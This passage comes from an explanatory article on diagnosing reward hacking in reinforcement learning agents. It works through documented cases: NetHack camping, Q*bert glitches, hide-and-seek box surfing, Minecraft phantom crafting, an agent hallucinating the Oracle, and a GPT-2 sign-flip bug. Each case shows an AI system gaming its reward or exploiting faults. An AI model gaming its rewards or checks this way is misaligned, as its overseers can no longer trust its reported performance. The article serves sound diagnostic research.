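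Coordinates brought difficulties of their own. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Whidden co-wrote, used a reward with four parts:

- 0.005 for each new coordinate
- 2 for each completed event, such as winning an important battle
- 2.5 times the fraction of its health that a Pokémon regains
- 0.5 for each level that the team gains, falling to a quarter of that once the levels add up to more than 22

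The lower rate for later levels is meant to prevent an exploit in which an agent spends its time fighting weak wild Pokémon to gain levels.

Without the coordinate reward, the agents reached none of the game's milestones. With a coordinate reward ten times larger, they rarely beat the first gym leader, one of the game's main opponents. In a variant with long episodes of fixed length, agents got as far as Cerulean City but avoided battles and menus to save steps for collecting coordinates.

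The healing reward had a more serious flaw. Agents normally started with a Pokémon called Squirtle. When they started with Bulbasaur instead, they reached the first milestone in 94 percent of test episodes but never reached the second, Cerulean City. The other agents shown in the comparison reached the city in 53 to 93 percent of episodes. Pleines and colleagues attribute the failure to exploitation of the healing reward. The reward formula helps explain this. An agent earns 1.25 when a Pokémon regains half its health, as much as for 250 new coordinates, and loses nothing when the Pokémon is hurt. It can therefore accumulate reward through repeated injury and healing, as with StarCraft's shields.

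This is the best-documented case in the group. The team trained each kind of agent five times, tested it at 25 points during training, and recorded milestones separately from the reward. A team that had tested only with Squirtle would have seen the agents reach Cerulean City and might have concluded that the healing reward was harmless.

### When people do some of the exploiting

NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, is harder to classify. To win, or "ascend", a player must go down through more than 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. Wins are too rare to learn from, so researchers usually use the change in the game's score at each step as the reward. The score rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper.

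A 2021 competition invited teams to build agents that could win NetHack. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly, without progressing towards ascension. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the organisers' report (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), suggests that learning only partly explains this behaviour.

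The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions and broke ties by median score. No agent ascended, so the score decided the ranking and teams had a strong incentive to maximise it. Hambro and colleagues say that agents were intentionally restricted to the top levels. The rules also allowed bots that used no learning, and such bots took the top three places overall.

Even among the entries that used neural networks, camping was not necessarily learned. Hambro and colleagues name RAPH, the winner of that category, as one of two entries that apparently stayed on the first level. But RAPH's team used reinforcement learning only for fighting and wrote the exploration routines by hand, so if RAPH did stay there, the hand-written rules are the more likely reason. The team may well have been exploiting the competition's scoring, but that is different from an agent learning to exploit its reward.

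The organisers found the pattern by analysing up to 12,288 games from each of the eight finalists. They recorded which levels the agents reached and how they died. Many starved, which fits with camping, because an agent easily runs out of food if it doesn't explore.

It is also unclear how much camping hurt the agents' progress. No agent ascended, so nobody can show that staying on the early levels reduced the number of ascensions. The overall winner's median score was 5,300, while human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million. Weak characters survive longer on the early levels, and camping may have been the best some agents could do. Depth is a more useful measure than ascension because it distinguishes between agents that are all far from winning.

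No change ended the camping during the competition. Hambro and colleagues recommended a new ranking, perhaps based on in-game achievements. Researchers still train on the score, but some now check it against another measure. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses the change in score as its main NetHack reward and also reports a measure of progress derived from human games, partly because expert players can ascend while deliberately keeping their scores low.

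### The evidence to look for

In each clear case, the investigators knew the reward, knew that training had produced the policy, and saw high or rising reward without matching progress on the intended task. The reward is essential to the diagnosis. On video, the burning boat in CoastRunners could be mistaken for a scripted racer with a steering bug. Its score distinguishes it, because a steering bug would be unlikely to beat human players on points.

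High reward helps distinguish exploitation from incompetence. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores well on the reward but badly on measures of the intended task, while an agent that hasn't learned the task usually scores badly on both.

The most informative record is a graph of the true reward and the proxy reward over training. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the two rose together at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. A team that compares them only early in training could therefore miss the problem. A poor proxy does not always lead to this collapse. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

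A gap between the two measures does not prove exploitation. In NetHack, it could reflect the teams' decisions or the difficulty of the game. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward and pursue it in new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The case for exploitation is much stronger when someone calculates that the odd behaviour earns more reward than the intended one, as OpenAI did for the lagoon. It is also much stronger when someone removes the extra reward and the behaviour stops, as Whidden found with the flowers.

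## What if an agent learned to exploit a bug?

In some games, a behavior results from both a bug and learning. The code contains a fault, and training explains why the agent keeps triggering it. A human player might trigger the fault once by accident and never repeat it, but if the fault increases the agent's reward, training reinforces the actions that led to it. Neither earlier example clearly combines the two, since the Elite Dangerous programmer's explanation of the bugged weapons didn't involve learning, and nobody has pointed to a bug behind what the CoastRunners agent learned.

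Showing that an agent learned to exploit a bug requires evidence of a software bug and evidence that training favoured the behaviour because of the reward the bug produced. Few known cases have equally strong evidence for both.

### A scoring glitch in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it, while being chased by enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolutionary search on an Atari version of the game.

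Their program started with a neural network of about 1.7 million parameters. In each round it made 798 variants by adding random noise to the parameters, had each variant play one game, and ranked the variants by score. It then moved the network towards the 50 best:

θ′ = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ is the old set of parameters and θ′ is the new one. The noise that produced the best variant is ε₁, the noise that produced the second best is ε₂, and so on, and σ sets the size of the changes. The weights w₁ to w₅₀ add up to 1 and fall from about 0.08 for the best variant to almost zero for the fiftieth.

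The game affects this formula only through the variants' ranking, so points from a bug count the same as points from changing colours. The best variant gets a weight of 0.08 whether it wins by ten points or by a million. One lucky game therefore has little effect, and the agent learns a behaviour only if variants keep scoring well with it round after round.

One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues called this an in-game bug and wrote that they did not know what caused it.

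The glitch was hard to trigger. The researchers trained three networks on Q*bert with their main settings and tested each one on 30 games with slightly different starts. The best network, which had learned the glitch, averaged 263,242 points but scored low in 22 of its 30 games. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A single million-point game would have added more than 30,000 to a 30-game average, so neither of them can have triggered the full glitch in these tests.

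At that success rate, a tester who watches three games to confirm such a report has about a 39% chance of seeing nothing unusual, assuming the games are independent. With ten games, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said that what happened "certainly doesn't look right" but that he doubted the arcade version would do the same. He did not know the home version's code. A fault therefore seems very likely, but nobody in either account located it, and it could be in the home version or in the software that ran it for the experiment.

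The evidence for learning is better. The search selected networks by score, and when the researchers tested the three networks earlier in training, the best average score was only 8,000. But a comparison with random play is missing. If a network that hopped at random after the first level also triggered the glitch in a quarter of its games, training would have contributed much less than it seems.

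The same search found another trick in Q*bert that apparently needs no bug. The agent waits until an enemy is beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, and the points for killing it are enough to earn back the lost life, so the agent can repeat the cycle indefinitely. Each rule involved seems to work as designed, as with the boat in CoastRunners, but a table of scores would not distinguish this trick from the glitch.

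### Box surfing and vanishing ramps

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment produced several exploits in a single environment, some more clearly bugs than others. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how two teams were trained against each other in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, the hiders get 1 if they are all out of the seekers' sight and lose 1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. Nobody scores during the first 40% of a game, when the seekers cannot move and the hiders can prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and the opposing team cannot unlock them.

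After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area before building. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there.

At 380 million games, the seekers began to surf. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves. Agents in this simulator move by applying a force to their own bodies, and the code allows this even when they aren't touching the ground. Because the seeker is holding the box, the box travels with it to the hiders' shelter.

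It is unclear whether surfing is a bug by a strict definition. The movement code worked as written, but its programmers probably never considered an agent standing on a box that it was also holding. Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of six stages of strategy that emerged from the competition, but they also list it among the unwanted behaviours caused by small inaccuracies in the environment. They did not remove it, and the hiders learned through training to counter it by locking every box before building.

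The hiders' trick with ramps is more clearly a bug, because walls in a physics simulator are supposed to stop ramps. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of hiders abusing the simulator's contact physics to get rid of ramps. A hider could push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle and force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

In an earlier exploit, hiders picked up a wall and backed away behind it forever. This required no physics error, because the first versions of the environment had no outer boundary. OpenAI added walls around the play area and a penalty of 10 for agents that went too far outside.

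These exploits are hard to detect from rewards. When one team's gain is the other's loss, both teams can improve a great deal while their rewards stay level, so Baker and colleagues warn against relying on reward. They also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many objects the agents locked. Surfing is unmistakable on video, but in these measurements it appeared only as a slight increase in box movement after the preparation phase.

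### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools, which they need to gather better materials. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an OpenAI project to train an agent that plays with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. The team first trained a network, called the foundation model, to imitate about 70,000 hours of online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes.

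The agent is rewarded for each item on the way to that goal. A crafting table is worth 1 point, a wooden pickaxe 1 and an iron pickaxe 4. Most items have a quota, so a second crafting table adds nothing, but every diamond pickaxe adds 8.

Dharna and colleagues explain how the agent was rewarded for items it had not made. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the game has filled in the crafting grid, the item shows up in the inventory anyway. The game records no crafting, and the player cannot use the item, but the reward code counted it as obtained. So the agent could collect its point for a crafting table without using any wood, but it then had no table on which to make a pickaxe.

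The game displayed an item that did not exist, and the reward code relied on the display. Fixing either fault would have stopped the agent from getting a reward for that item. For instance, the reward could have depended on crafting events, which the glitch did not produce.

Accounts differ on how much damage this did. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected phantom crafting was the main reason agents trained directly from the foundation model failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that such an agent learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, which in normal play requires working pickaxes, and got stuck only at smelting the ore. The two accounts may describe different training runs, or the glitch may have slowed the agent without stopping it. The glitch also cannot have worked reliably for every recipe,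 because an agent that could phantom-craft diamond pickaxes would have collected 8 points for each, without limit, and this one's total reward levelled off near 13.

A second agent provides the most useful evidence. Before reinforcement learning, the team gave a copy of the foundation model extra training on videos of the early game, in which people repeatedly make crafting tables and simple tools. This agent did not learn phantom crafting, and it eventually made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its games. Dharna and colleagues suggest that it already knew how to craft properly, and that an agent able to use real tools gets far more reward from them than from phantom ones. Since both agents faced the same glitch and the same reward, whether training led to the exploit seems to have depended on what the agent could do beforehand.

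### Hallucinating the Oracle

NetHack is the dungeon game in which many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels. One standard research task in the game gives an agent a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The reward is so rare that agents trained on it alone learn nothing useful.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second source of reward. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of messages that NetHack displays during play, such as "The door opens.", and asked which was the better sign of progress. From these choices they trained a reward model that gives each message a number. During training the agent received

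0.1 × (reward for messages) + 10 × (reward for the task).

With this combination the agent reached the Oracle in about 30% of games, by the task's own count. Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%, but the lower one comes from the people who ran the experiment. When they watched the agent, they found that it almost never left the first level. It did the following instead:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
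2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. In NetHack a hallucinating character sees monsters in the shape of other creatures.
3. It approached another monster without attacking, even if the monster attacked first.
4. If the monster took on the Oracle's appearance while the agent was beside it, the task code registered a success.

NetHack was working properly, since hallucination is supposed to disguise monsters. The bug was in the reward code, which judged success by what a nearby character looked like. It is similar to the mistyped plus sign that causes a driver to learn to crash.

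The evidence that training produced the behaviour is unusually good, because Klissarov and colleagues varied the training while leaving the bug in place. Agents that received only the task reward never found the trick. Agents whose message reward came from giving Llama 2 nearly the same instructions in different words didn't find it either, and learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The researchers also repaired the check so that a success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on the repaired task still found the Oracle, though less often.

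Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". Each reward looked harmless alone, but the message reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and the task reward then led it to use those skills on a yellow mold. Dharna and colleagues note that earlier agents had not found this exploit, which fits Krakovna and colleagues' prediction about stronger learners. So even if one agent finds no exploits, a studio can't assume that the next one won't.

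### When the scripted AI does the fighting

In the StarCraft II battles where agents farmed regenerating shields, Samvelyan and colleagues wanted each unit to learn to fight for itself. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about an early experiment that used the plain reward for winning. The reward rose steadily, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to walk out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought the battle.

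The agents learned to leave through training, while the built-in AI, which is scripted and fairly good at combat, handled the fighting. An observer who took the skilful fighting as evidence of learning would have been mistaken about what the agents had learned.

Comparing the reward with a separate record of the intended task catches most flawed rewards, but that check also fails here. The natural record is the percentage of battles won, but the reward was already based on winning, and the agents' side did win. The team wanted the agents to win by their own commands, which win rate doesn't measure. With a log of which program issued each command, the team would have seen the handoff immediately.

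The published version of the benchmark also removes a smaller piece of scripted help. In the ordinary game, an idle unit under attack fires back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the agents' units with copies that do not fire back automatically, so any shot they fire comes from a learned decision. They left the enemy's units unchanged.

### Flawed reward or flawed environment?

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well within the rules. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has bugs or gaps that let the agent bypass the challenge. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together define the task.

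Dharna and colleagues classify the StarCraft case by how it was fixed. They call it a flawed environment because the team changed what happens at the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. They add that it would have been a flawed reward if the team had penalised agents for triggering the takeover.

Classifying a fault by how it was fixed can't tell us what caused it, because the fix is chosen after the behaviour appears. Suppose two studios run the same code and end up with the same policy, but one changes the boundary and the other adds a penalty. By this rule, the first studio had a faulty environment and the second a faulty reward, although everything that produced the behaviour was identical. The rule also can't classify the Q*bert glitch, which nobody in these accounts repaired, and it puts the hiders who ran away behind a wall in both categories, because OpenAI changed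 both the environment and the reward.

A weaker form of the rule has some merit. The system determines which repairs would work before anyone chooses one. The StarCraft handoff needed both a boundary that returned control to the scripted AI and a reward for wins however they came about. If either is removed, the agent no longer gains by leaving. Asking which was the real cause is a bit like asking whether a fire was due to the match or the oxygen. Most of the cases here have the same structure.

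| Case | The fault or gap | What training added | Changes that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert glitch | Unknown | Hopping that sometimes sets off the glitch | Repair the fault once someone finds it, or cap the points for each level |
| Box surfing | Agents can push themselves along without touching the ground | Climbing onto a box and riding it | Require contact with the ground, or penalise riding |
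| Ramps through walls | The physics engine lets a ramp pass through a wall | Pushing the ramp into a corner at the right angle | Repair the physics, or penalise hiders for missing ramps |
| Phantom crafting | The game shows an unmade item, and the reward code counts it | Closing the inventory early | Repair the inventory, or reward crafting events |
| Hallucinated Oracle | The success check goes by appearance | Finding and eating a yellow mold | Ignore successes during hallucination |
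| StarCraft handoff | Units that leave the area return to scripted control | Walking out of the area | Change the boundary, or penalise leaving |

Changing the boundary is safer than penalizing the agent for leaving, because it works whatever the reward values are. A penalty, like the finishing bonus in the boat race, works only if it is large enough. If a StarCraft agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, always loses when it fights for itself, and always wins when it leaves, then leaving is still the better choice under any penalty below 2.

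Whether something is a software bug depends only on what the programmers intended, not on how it is repaired. The ramps and the Oracle check are therefore bugs, since nobody wants walls that let objects through or a success check that a hallucination can satisfy. Box surfing and the StarCraft handoff are arguable. In the handoff, one program may have been supposed to give control of stray units to the built-in AI, but the programmers of the other had not allowed for it.

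*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), an older collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary search, sorts its cases differently. Its category "unintended debugging" covers searches that reveal hidden faults in code. Lehman and Clune also co-wrote the newer collection. Their earlier label avoids the problem with repairs, because a search can reveal a bug that nobody ever fixes. It also leaves out cases like CoastRunners, where there was apparently no bug to reveal. But it describes what the researchers gained from the episode and explains little about why the agent behaved as it did. Q*bert fits the label only partly, because the search showed that a fault existed but the researchers still did not know what it was.

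Neither scheme handles learned simulators well. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber in which neural networks learned to imitate the shooter Doom and an agent then trained entirely inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing, and it could even make a fireball fade as it formed, which real Doom does not allow. The flaw was an error in what the networks had learned about the game, rather than a faulty line of code that someone could correct.

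### Training agents to find bugs

Learning agents can find bugs by accident, and game companies have been trying for years to make them do so on purpose. *Wuji* (2019), by Yan Zheng and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese publisher NetEase, combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning to train agents that tried both to win and to reach unfamiliar parts of a game. The agents found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Joakim Bergdahl and colleagues at EA, took a similar approach. The tester chooses a reward, and agents trained on it explore more of the game and find exploits.

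An agent used for testing is supposed to exploit the game, so the worry is that it will miss bugs. The tester still has to choose the reward carefully. An agent that trains only to win will learn to avoid any bug that lowers its score, such as a hole in the floor that kills it, so testers may seldom see the bug.

Rewarding novelty helps with this but brings back the problem of the flowers in Pokémon Red. In their hide-and-seek world, Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When only the boxes' positions counted, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When the boxes' rotation and speed counted too, there were far more ways for a situation to be new, and the agents moved the boxes much less. A testing agent with such a reward could spend its time on trivial variations and leave most of the game untested.

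Agents can also take a long time to find a bug. The hide-and-seek agents needed 34 hours of large-scale training to reach the stage of locking ramps, and they learned to surf much later. A short test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a game is free of exploitable bugs. When an agent does get an absurd score, a person still has to work out which code is wrong.

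## If the system did learn, what besides its reward could be the cause?

An NPC may learn a behaviour in training for reasons other than reward exploitation. For example, a learned driver may keep hitting other cars because hitting them earns points. But the training code may also have left rival cars out of the driver's observations, or the driver may have trained only on empty tracks, copied recordings of rough human drivers, or stopped training too early. Of these explanations, only exploitation requires that crashing earned more than clean driving under the reward that the training code actually computed.

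### Faulty observations

An agent acts on the numbers that its training code supplies, and these may not match what people see on screen. *OpenAI Baselines: DQN* (OpenAI, 2017) describes an agent that played the Atari game Seaquest badly. To save computation, the program converted the game's images to greyscale, but a wrong setting for green made the fish disappear. The low score was already evidence against reward exploitation, and the team found the fault by looking at the converted images. OpenAI then added a function to Gym, its toolkit of training environments, that lets a researcher see what the agent sees while playing.

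Missing information can also cause a more specific oddity. OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played the battle game Dota 2. At first its observations did not include shrapnel zones, which are areas of falling projectiles that human players can see. OpenAI (2018) reported that the networks' characters learned to walk out of these zones but not to avoid entering them, because the networks could detect only the characters' falling health. A reward that favoured taking damage would not explain this behaviour, because the characters should then have stayed in the zones.

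### Faulty episode endings

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards

r + γV(s′).

Here r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the estimated value of the new state, and γ is the discount factor. If the character has died, there is no future reward to count, so the target is just r. A time limit is different because the program stops an episode that could have continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that if the agent is supposed to keep performing well after the limit, the algorithm should keep the γV(s′) term when time runs out.

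Suppose a guard earns 1 point for every step it stays hidden, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A hiding place where it could stay forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. When time runs out, the correct training target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but code that treats the time limit as a death uses 1. Training then lowers the estimated value of the guard's hiding place, even if it was safe, and the guard may learn to abandon good cover. Abandoning cover earns it nothing, so this is a bug in the training code, not reward exploitation.

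Similar mistakes occur in published software. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists several that raised no error message. In one program for StarCraft battles, dead units kept producing filler steps, and the algorithm trained on these as if they were real. An early version of Tianshou, a library of learning algorithms, dropped any reward that an agent earned while its opponent was moving.

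### Why reward curves miss many bugs

Gou and Lu also planted faults. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, including a pendulum and a hopping robot, and altered the observations, actions, rewards or episode endings that passed between the simulator and the training program. A fault could affect a single value, a small share of the values, or all of them.

When a fault affected no more than 10% of values, checking whether the reward had risen enough during training caught at most 10% of faulty runs on any task, and comparing the final reward with that of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. A normal-looking reward curve is therefore weak evidence that the training code is correct.

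But most of the faults that escaped these checks did little harm. Of 728 runs with such faults, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones. So an investigator who finds a bug in the training code must still show that it caused the strange behaviour. The four tasks were fairly simple and gave frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu caution that the result may not hold where rewards are rare or tasks are long, as in many games.

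Replacing every reward with zero in a pendulum task produced a result that could easily be mistaken for reward exploitation. The training log showed a total of 0, the best possible score on that task, while the policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639. We would expect the same combination of high recorded reward and poor performance from an agent like the CoastRunners boat. But every policy earned the same zero, so the agent had nothing to exploit.

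Gou and Lu recommend keeping a step ledger. One program records what the environment received and returned, another records what the trainer sent and received, and a comparison finds the first step where the two records differ. The ledger caught the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they used it, and on the pendulum it added a median of 3% to training time. It can't detect mistakes inside the environment, because if a game's code computes the wrong reward and passes it on correctly, the two records will agree.

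### A reward with the wrong sign

The clearest example of a mistyped reward comes from a language model, GPT-2. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training it to continue passages of text in a positive tone, using a reward based on human ratings. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the output close to natural language, so the model learned to write fluent text with the worst possible ratings. The raters were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

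It was clearly a software bug, because the code did not do what its programmers meant it to do. It is less obvious whether it was also reward exploitation.

The case for calling it only a bug is that the researchers had chosen a sensible reward, but the code directly rewarded bad output, so the model was not exploiting a loophole. Calling it exploitation might lead a team to redesign a reward that needed only its sign corrected.

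The case for calling a reversed reward sign exploitation is that the learning algorithm did the same thing as in CoastRunners, strengthening whatever earned reward. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues also covers it, because the definition applies regardless of why the intended and coded rewards differ. If the intended reward is R₂ and the code computes R₁ = −R₂, then J₁(π) = −J₂(π) for every policy π, so any improvement under R₁ is an equal loss under R₂.

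The disagreement is over whether the specification is the running code or the design that the code was supposed to carry out. The model satisfied the code perfectly but did the opposite of what the design required.

It seems best to call the case both a bug and exploitation, because the team has to fix the bug and also retrain or throw away the policy that learned from it. The missing fish in Seaquest, by contrast, were a bug that the agent did not exploit.

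Models in OpenAI's GPT-2 project also seem to have exploited their reward without a bug. When the researchers trained models to summarise articles, they told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The models learned to copy whole sentences, and the raters preferred the copies to summaries written by people. OpenAI thinks the raters were probably using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

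### What counts as a fault

In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) tried to catalogue the errors people make when building learning agents. They examined 761 questions and bug reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub, set aside ordinary programming mistakes, and found 27 faults specific to deep reinforcement learning, which they sorted into 11 types. These include failing to detect the end of an episode, updating the wrong network, and forgetting to make the agent explore.

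Nikanjam and colleagues then surveyed 19 researchers and developers. The most familiar faults were missing exploration, a badly chosen amount of exploration, and a wrong rule for updating the agent's policy or value estimates, each of which 89% of respondents had encountered. Three respondents raised problems with defining the task, including its reward function, but the team did not consider these directly related to program faults.

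*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) defines faults differently. It extends the earlier catalogue using 2,787 posts and focuses on developers who apply ready-made learning algorithms. Its list of faults includes poorly designed rewards, rewards too rare to learn from, and too few training episodes. By this standard the CoastRunners reward was a fault, though Nikanjam and colleagues would probably have left it out. We can't use either catalogue to determine whether an agent exploited its reward, because both classify developers' mistakes rather than how those mistakes affected training.

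Different faults can also produce the same behaviour, which makes it hard to work out which one is present. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that would measure how much explanation methods help. Such methods might, for example, highlight the pixels that influenced an action or break an agent's reward down by source.

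In the proposed benchmark, researchers plant a known fault in an agent's environment or training code. They then give a language model the broken agent, its code and one explanation method, and ask it to repair the agent. The score is

(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. P_post is the agent's performance after the repair, P_broken its performance with the fault, and P_clean the performance of an agent that never had the fault. For comparison, the model also attempts each repair without any explanation method, and again after being told what the fault is.

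One planned environment is a six-by-six grid with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1, and pits that cost 5. Four of its faults could all make an agent settle for small treasures:

- **Reward hacking:** a penalty on each step makes it pay to hover near small treasures.
- **Reward imbalance:** a large treasure is worth only 1.5, so crossing the grid to reach one may not be worthwhile.
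- **Reward clipping:** the training code cuts off high rewards, so large and small treasures count the same.
- **Myopia:** the discount factor is 0.3 when it should be 0.99. A large treasure three steps away is then worth 0.3³ × 10 = 0.27, less than the 0.3 for a small one a single step away.

Rachum and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, where the reward adds a perverse incentive, from reward imbalance, where a value is only set badly. A developer can use this distinction to find which line to change, but not to separate exploitation from other causes. In both cases, if staying near small treasures earns more than crossing the grid, the reward is misspecified and an agent can exploit it. Clipping and myopia are easier to distinguish from these two. If we add up the original treasure values without clipping or discounting, an agent with either fault will score worse than one that goes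 for the large treasures.

Rachum and colleagues have published only their study design, so there are no figures yet for how often explanation methods help a model find or repair these faults. They predict that at least one method will make some repairs worse by drawing attention to a real but irrelevant symptom.

In a 2021 experiment, Olson and colleagues tested whether non-experts could identify the flaw in a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship's position. The share who identified it rose from 57% to 90% when they saw altered game screens that would have changed the agent's action. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one observation fault in one game.

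### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a wrong goal from a correct reward.

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

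In the training levels, running to the right end and going for the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not train the agent to prefer the coin. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which suggests it had simply learned to move right.

The agent's score on the new levels can be misleading, because coins often lie on the way to the end and an agent can collect many of them without aiming for them. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent.

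Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by how much reward the strange behaviour earns. The CoastRunners boat scored highly while it circled, but the CoinRun agent missed reward whenever it ran past a coin. The boat also misbehaved in the game it had trained on, while the CoinRun agent did what its designers wanted until they moved the coin.

A low score in new levels could also mean that the agent has lost its skills. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin but reached the end. They also gave a formal test, which compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in a run:

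p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The probability of the run is p_agt if the policy is pursuing some goal, represented by a reward function R. It is p_dev if the policy is a "device" d, which follows a fixed pattern without pursuing a goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

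In a small grid world, this test gave a policy that went to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. It gave a policy that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so investigators usually have to judge competence from how the agent plays.

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can behave very much like one with a badly designed reward. In another of their experiments, an agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An observer might reasonably have guessed that keys earned points.

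Developers can remedy goal misgeneralisation by varying the training levels, without changing the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. Varying the levels would probably not have helped in CoastRunners, because circling would still have earned reward in any lagoon with reappearing targets.

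Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment as part of a task's specification, so on their view one could reasonably call the CoinRun levels misspecified. But no unintended behaviour outscored the intended one during training, so there was no reward for the agent to exploit.

### Behaviour copied from others

A driving AI trained only on recordings of players has no reward to exploit. If it cuts across the grass at one corner, the recorded players may have done the same. If they didn't, the AI may have copied them imperfectly or reached a situation the recordings don't cover.

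Some agents, like the Minecraft agent that discovered phantom crafting, learn first from recordings and then from rewards. With such an agent, it helps to test a copy saved between the two stages. If that copy already shows the behaviour, the later reward did not create it, though it may have made it more common.

Agents can also learn to copy because copying earns reward. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, another character always visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced that character with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and collected negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was correct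 and following had worked throughout training.

### Too little training

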